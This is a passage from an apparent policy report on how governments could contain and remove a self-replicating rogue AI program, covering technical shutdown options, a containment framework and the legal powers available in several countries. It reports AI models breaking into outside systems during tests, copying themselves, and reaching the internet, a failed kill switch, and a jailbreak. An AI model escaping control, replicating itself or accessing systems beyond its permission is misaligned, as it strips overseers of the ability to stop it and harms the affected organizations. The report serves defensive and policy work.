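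- **There would have to be enough warheads.** A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.
- **The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people.** It could knock out the electricity grid and the computers that people needed to fight whatever was left of the program.
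- **Other nuclear powers would have to hold back.** To them, the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew which data centers to target, they could cut the power instead.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but possibly harder. One approach is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are probably outside the country. Another approach is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a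 day before failing. Domain names also exist mainly for people's convenience, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would need them.

Disconnecting the physical network would be more thorough. But the internet has over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, so disconnecting everything is not feasible. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

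None of these shutdowns would remove any copies of the program. They would lower r in the growth model, but they would also lower c, because defenders would have to organize the cleanup without the internet. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm outbreak had the same problem. A long shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety systems and the control of power plants.

Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, though still highly speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up computing power so that the rogue program had less. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would enter infected machines and delete the program. A hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers, beat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that no hunter can meet all three requirements, since the restrictions that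 keep it under control may also make it too weak to win. But its owners could give it entire data centers, while the rogue program would have only the computing power it could steal.

A hunter program that spread by itself would have the same problem as Welchia, the worm that removed another worm. The hunter would have to copy itself about as fast as its target, across machines nobody had tested it on. It would be safer to use AI to find copies and prepare repairs, then let the machines' owners decide whether to apply them. This would be slower than a self-spreading hunter, but it would still speed up removal without adding a second program that somebody might have to remove.

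All three options look bad partly because Vermeer considered only what one country could do alone and at short notice. The methods that have worked against botnets mostly involved many parties acting locally, with some preparation. Vermeer likewise concludes that coordination before a crisis would open up better options.

### Containing a program before removing it

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes an order for these methods in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The first stage is containment, which stops a program from operating freely by targeting the data centers, networks and power it needs to run, and, for a very advanced AI, robots and factories. Copies may survive this stage, so the next is "threat neutralization", which gets rid of the program. Officials have to finish it before they restore the networks and power, or the remaining copies could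 run again.

This resembles the difference between takedown and cleanup. Botnet defenders could put off cleanup for years, but containing an AI program might involve a network shutdown that would harm the public more every day. Gruetzemacher notes that the only sure alternative to finding every copy would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware.

The plan includes two kinds of containment, circuit breakers and escalation. Circuit breakers act automatically when activity crosses a preset limit, and people can reset them quickly, as with trading halts on stock exchanges. They are meant for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow. If a circuit breaker fails, the result should be disconnection, as in Control Room. Escalation is for an AI that is working against the people trying to stop it. Officials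 deliberately take stronger and stronger steps and keep each one in place until they are sure the threat is gone.

There are three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against the program |
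| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks | Disconnecting networks, denying computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

Class 0 covers anything that affects no more than a single data center. Officials should move to a higher class only when the program is doing about as much damage as the stronger measures would. This rule is a sensible way to prevent overreaction, but it doesn't suit exponential growth well. If a program doubled every week, the damage would lag behind the number of copies, and the least disruptive time to act would be long before the damage justified it. Officials would need to consider expected damage as well as the damage so far.

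It could also be difficult to tell an accident from an attack while it is happening. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was attribution, or working out who or what was behind the attack. Circuit breakers have the advantage that nobody has to settle that question before using them. Gruetzemacher points out that they are also politically easier to prepare.

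The framework leaves out detection and verification, on the grounds that the response should work even if those go badly. That is plausible for an automatic breaker but much less so for removing individual copies, since defenders have to find a copy before they can delete it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 measures rely on the program needing infrastructure that authorities can reach, which might not be the case if it had spread to consumer devices.

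### What defenders could prepare

Barnett and colleagues list the tools governments would need to halt dangerous AI work and rate how ready the technology is. Governments could already track shipments of AI chips, inspect data centers and install ways to shut off the chips there; the only obstacles are political and financial. Protecting model weights from theft still needs significant work. Chips that reliably report their own location, and ways to monitor consumer hardware, don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

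Their ratings fit the pattern of the four cases. Governments could soon know where most of the powerful chips are and how to switch them off, but they would have almost no such control over private computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines from any monitoring unless dangerous models have already spread widely. That condition may be met sooner than they would like, because anyone can already download the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, and restricting future releases wouldn't recall them.

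For emergencies, they suggest stricter identity checks by cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites. These "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out, would make it harder for a program to earn money and rent servers. In the growth model, the checks lower r for every copy that tries to rent a server, including copies nobody has found. Cutting r from 0.69 to 0.35 would slow growth as much as removing an extra 29% of the copies every week.

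Such checks have weaknesses. Criminals already rent servers with stolen identities, and a program that breaks into machines doesn't have to pass any check. Some companies would refuse to do the checks or would do them carelessly. Every lawful customer would also have to give up some privacy.

Partial cooperation would help more against a self-sustaining AI program than it did against Conficker, where a single uncooperative registry could have undone the effort. A cloud company that doesn't check its customers can host only as many copies of the program as its suitable GPUs can run. If the large companies checked their customers and a few small ones didn't, the program would have fewer places to run, and defenders would know where to look first.

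Cloud companies and internet providers could also agree now on whom to call and what evidence they would need before suspending a machine. ICANN had to do much of this in a little under three weeks during the Conficker emergency. If a program's copies doubled every week, there would be eight times as many after three weeks.

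## Who could lawfully order an AI program shut down today?

If an AI program were spreading across American computers today, a judge could probably authorize the FBI to delete it from the machines it had broken into. If the program rented its servers and paid for them honestly, the cloud companies could close its accounts, but it's hard to find an official who could make them. Nobody could order the removal of every copy in the world.

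Several US authorities have powers that might apply to an AI program. Congress wrote these powers with human criminals or foreign governments in mind, so each fits only partly.

| Who acts | Power | What it requires | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate judge | Rule 41 warrant | Probable cause of a computer-damage crime, with damaged computers in at least five districts | Hijacked computers in the United States |
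| District judge | Fraud or wiretapping injunction | A person committing fraud or illegal interception | Defendants, and companies such as registries and hosts |
| President, usually through the Treasury | Emergency economic powers | A threat that comes largely from abroad | Americans' dealings with the program and its money |
| Commerce Department | Export controls | An export of something the rules cover | The company that holds the model |
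| Homeland Security Department | AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | One of four kinds of incident | The largest developers' own services |

### A warrant when nobody is guilty

The FBI can use one warrant to clean computers across the country only if it is investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the computer-damage offense. A person commits this offense by knowingly sending out code and intentionally causing damage, by intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly causing damage, or by intentionally breaking in and accidentally causing damage and loss. All three versions require a person to have acted intentionally, so an intrusion that no human intended may not be a crime.

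Criminal liability for an AI agent's hacking depends on how the agent came to do it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes three cases. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty, as they would be with any other hacking tool. If a user gives an agent a vague goal and it breaks into a computer to achieve it, a court would ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether the user had deliberately avoided finding out what the agent was doing. The hardest case is an agent that does something neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have expected. Prosecutors would struggle to prove criminal intent unless someone had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls.

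Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at another firm, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that recklessness could fill the gap. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and left them one link to the outside. The lawyers argue that a company that does this could be liable under the second version of the offense. That seems to stretch the wording. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access still has to be intentional, and OpenAI meant its agents to attack test targets, not Hugging Face. Both precedents they rely on involved intentional access. Morris released his worm on purpose, and Porsche deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage. Cohen and colleagues accept that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

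None of this would be likely to stop the FBI in the first days of an outbreak. Investigators need only probable cause that somebody committed a crime, and they don't have to name a suspect. An unknown program on thousands of hijacked computers would look very much like a criminal's work. But if a developer later showed that its model had escaped by accident, investigators' grounds for another warrant would weaken as they learned more about the accident.

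Prosecutors could answer that the later intrusions were intentional if someone knew what the program was doing and left it running. A judge reasoned somewhat similarly in a civil case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's shopping agent kept entering customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told the company to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the judge focused on what happened after that warning, not on whether a human had directed each visit. The order against Perplexity is on hold while an appeals court considers it.

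The FBI could also ask computer owners for permission to remove the program, as it did before uninstalling Coreflood, but that would be far too slow if the program kept copying itself.

### Servers that the program pays for

A nationwide cleanup warrant also requires that the computers have been damaged. A rented server isn't damaged, because its owner agreed to run whatever the customer put on it. So the rule that works best for hijacked machines wouldn't cover a program that rented its servers like an ordinary cloud customer.

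If the program used a rented server to attack other people's computers, or paid with a stolen card, the server would probably hold evidence of a crime. A judge in the server's district could then issue an ordinary warrant to search or seize it. Investigators would first need to find each server, then apply to a judge in its district. Rule 41 has a separate provision for computers whose location has been hidden, which might help if the program used Tor. That provision also requires a crime, though not necessarily one involving damage to computers.

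Now suppose the program earned its money from freelance work and attacked nobody. No general US law forbids a program from running without an operator. The cloud company could still close the account under its terms of service without anyone's permission, for example because the customer had given a false name. But it could also refuse to close the account in order to keep a paying customer, and a prosecutor would have little to threaten it with. A state or city could sue under public nuisance law, but it would have to persuade a judge that the program was dangerous even though it had not yet done any harm.

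### Fraud injunctions and emergency economic powers

Prosecutors could seek an injunction against fraud or wiretapping, as they did against Gameover Zeus. But the statutes that authorize these injunctions, sections 1345 and 2521, refer to a "person" who is breaking the law. If a program sent out false invoices or captured passwords, prosecutors could sue a John Doe on the theory that somebody was behind it. That theory would be reasonable at first, but harder to maintain as evidence grew that the program's behavior was an accident. If the program only stole computing power, that might not count as fraud or wiretapping.

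The president's emergency economic powers are broader in that they don't require proof of a crime. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block property and transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the United States. A program that started in an American laboratory might not qualify as such a threat. Blocking property would also be hard if the program had no foreign owner, even if *Van Loon*, the Tornado Cash ruling, didn't protect the program.

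Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) an "even shakier" basis than export law for an order against an AI model. The act protects "informational materials", which may include a model's output. A related order on foreign technology was designed to keep out foreign products rather than restrict exports of American ones. Sanctions could still help restrict the program's use of money, because exchanges and cloud companies obey them. They prohibit Americans from dealing with certain parties, but they don't authorize anyone to delete a file from someone else's computer.

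### How the Commerce Department switched off two models

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

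The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could help people find and exploit security holes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes former White House adviser David Sacks, who compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

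On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department often sends these to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim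 controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, though that doesn't readily explain cutting off Canadians.

The bigger legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control:

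- **The weights.** These are the clearest fit, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them.
- **Particular outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled "technology" if they are needed to use something else that the rules cover. The letter didn't single out any outputs.
- **All use of the model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest support.

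In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of software wasn't an export if they handed over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because people can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners still exclude that version.

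Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court little time to rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

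The order shows how fast a government can shut down an AI model if one company runs every copy and chooses to obey. It would not have stopped a copy outside Anthropic's control, which could send itself to a server in Brazil without a license. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so this kind of order probably can't cover many open-weight models, which are the most likely basis for a self-spreading program.

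Since June the administration has also relied on cooperation. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would work with the government before releasing their most powerful models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if a released model got out of control.

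### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for the purpose.

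Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it offers an AI system to others, for example through a hosted service, and took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The system must have needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at normal cloud prices. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. Homeland Security could order it to do any of these things after one of four kinds of incident:

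- Something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Getting into its own weights without permission is one example.

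Only the second kind requires harm, so the department could act early against a program that might multiply. But something minor, such as an agent falsifying a log entry, could also technically qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first.

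No judge would have to approve the order beforehand. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, keep the weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the department within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill doesn't say whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

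This is less protection in advance than botnet operators get, since a judge approves the orders against them, even when only one side is present. A large AI company would probably get a better hearing afterwards, because it can afford lawyers and has a strong reason to appear. But a business that depended on the model would have no right under the bill to challenge the order, even though the order might hurt it more than it hurt the developer.

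Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum fine, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, so few would refuse to comply for long. The reporting deadline is much weaker, because companies could take 15 days to tell the department about an incident, and a program that doubled weekly would have more than four times as many copies by then. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

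### Copies elsewhere and incidents during tests

An order under the bill would bind the company, and a company can switch off only what it controls. If somebody stole a model's weights, the developer could obey the order while the stolen copy kept running. The bill might also cover a cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model, if it earned enough from doing so, but it wouldn't cover one that only rents out machines.

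The dollar thresholds also leave out a lot. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the Palisade experiment, probably cost far less than $100 million to train, and a program running it would have no revenue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers release their weights. CISA might therefore be able to cover companies that publish open models, but those companies still couldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded.

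The bill's other gap is that it doesn't count incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may therefore not cover it.

Homeland Security could argue from the bill's text, which defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", that agents attacking another company's servers have clearly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that phrase describes the whole exercise. Even if the department won that point, the bill probably wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI didn't offer to anyone. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't cover the research model that reached the internet from OpenAI's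 training environment in September. The June jailbreak isn't an obvious fit either, since people misused the model, though one could say that a jailbroken model is acting against its developer's instructions. The bill might not have applied to either incident, although its sponsors present it as a response to both.

This would be fairly easy to fix. The exclusion reasonably lets developers provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without triggering a government order, but it could end as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test, whether or not the developer has released the model.

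### Arguments over the bill

Supporters mostly argue that a basic safeguard is missing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed when it was needed in September, which supports his point. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, adds that customers will trust agents more if developers can stop them, so the requirement could help the industry.

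CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the mandatory switch a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year. The piece argues that attackers would look for ways to trigger an AI shutdown, possibly while banks or power grids depended on the model. It also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can turn it off, and argues that revenue and computing cost are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is.

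The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks because the government wouldn't hold a key. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and under the bill the company would still do so itself. The worry about disruption is better founded. CISA would have to consider disruption and ways to move users to a backup system when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't require a working backup before a shutdown. Foreign customers also have reason to worry, though after June that would be true even without the bill.

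TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea in principle, makes some of the same criticisms in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaving itself a way back into a network. Criminals can also run open or foreign models that US orders can't reach. Marlin considers detection "the real bottleneck", and the delays in OpenAI's response in July suggest this is right.

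By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would keep states from adding their own rules in those areas. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that disagreement could hold up AI legislation generally.

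### Europe, Britain and Australia

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The United States is still debating such a power.

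Article 93 doesn't set a revenue threshold, and the Commission can act on a serious risk without waiting for an incident. Otherwise, the EU law has the same gaps as the American bill. The request goes to the provider, who may be unable to recall a stolen or downloaded copy, and the law generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is also a product safety law, and its procedures suit a faulty model better than one that is spreading quickly.

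Britain has no comparable law for AI. In May 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let the government shut down data centers and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Without such a law, ministers would have to adapt older powers. Warrants for hacking into equipment under the Investigatory Powers Act are for obtaining information, so they are poorly suited to deleting a program. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is a better fit, because it lets ministers make regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm, including to communications or energy supplies. Those regulations can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, but they lapse after 30 days and would apply only in the United Kingdom.

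Australia's closest powers are its data disruption warrants and emergency cyber assistance. The warrants depend on a crime, so they raise the same difficulty as Rule 41 if nobody has committed one. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues in IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet* that a kill switch should be a last resort. He would put more effort into limiting what each agent can access and making a named person responsible for it. This is good advice for a company using agents, but it doesn't help with an agent that no company operates.

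Of the national laws already on the books, Japan's may fit best, because police can use it without knowing who is responsible.

### Nobody to call the meeting

No international body is responsible for organizing the removal of an AI program. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, sort AI agents by how much common governance they have. One organization may control all the agents, several organizations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may operate in open environments, using public infrastructure with no central authority over them. Reid and colleagues find that any one organization is less able to apply the available controls at each step, and that no existing actor is responsible for managing some of the risks.

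Europol working with the FBI is probably the nearest thing to a coordinator, as in the operations against Sality and the ransomware suppliers. They know which companies to call, and they have practice in keeping a plan secret and acting together on the same day. But Europol supports national police on serious crime, so an outbreak that began as an accident might not clearly fall within its mandate. It also couldn't order a cloud company in Singapore to do anything. The contact points under the Budapest Convention also deal with crime, mainly preserving evidence. ICANN could do little about a program that didn't need domain names. Government AI safety institutes know the models best, but they mostly test them and have no power over anyone's servers.

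In practice, somebody would start without a mandate, as the Conficker volunteers did. Cloud companies can suspend their own customers, and police can act at home while they wait for other countries. That could work well for the first few days, but sooner or later participants would disagree about whether to disconnect a network that hospitals also use, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute. Marlin makes the same complaint about the American bill, saying that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. A government could at least give one national agency the job now, without a treaty, and have it practice with the large cloud companies.

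### Suing the developer

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

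The nuisance claim targets a company's practices, whereas in the older cases about rotten poultry and diseased trees, officials acted against the dangerous thing itself. A judge could order OpenAI to test its models differently or keep a reliable halt system, and could enforce the order with penalties large enough to matter to the company. This may prevent a future escape, but it is too slow to be a response to one, since the suit came four months after the break-in.

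Victims can also sue, but under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act they would have the same difficulty proving intent as prosecutors. Negligence is easier to prove, because a plaintiff has to show only that the company didn't take reasonable care. A new California law also generally prevents defendants from escaping civil liability just because the AI acted autonomously. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that US courts are unlikely to go further and make AI developers pay regardless of fault. In the EU, new product liability rules will make it easier to bring claims over defective software from December.

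The threat of liability gives developers a reason to prevent escapes, but it might also discourage them from disclosing escapes that happen. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Cohen and colleagues recount that two of the three hadn't noticed. If disclosing break-ins mainly brought lawsuits, companies might search for them less carefully. A law could reduce that risk by requiring prompt reports and lowering the penalties for companies that make them. The AI Kill Switch Act would do a little of this by requiring officials setting a fine to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily.

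A lawsuit could still help indirectly against a program that is already running elsewhere. A court could make the developer hand over records that help defenders recognize copies, or pay to clean up the machines. An injunction could stop the developer from running more copies. None of this would stop a copy on somebody else's server, and the developer might not be allowed to enter that server to remove it. If the person who released the program were a student with no money, as Morris was, there might be nobody to pay for the cleanup.
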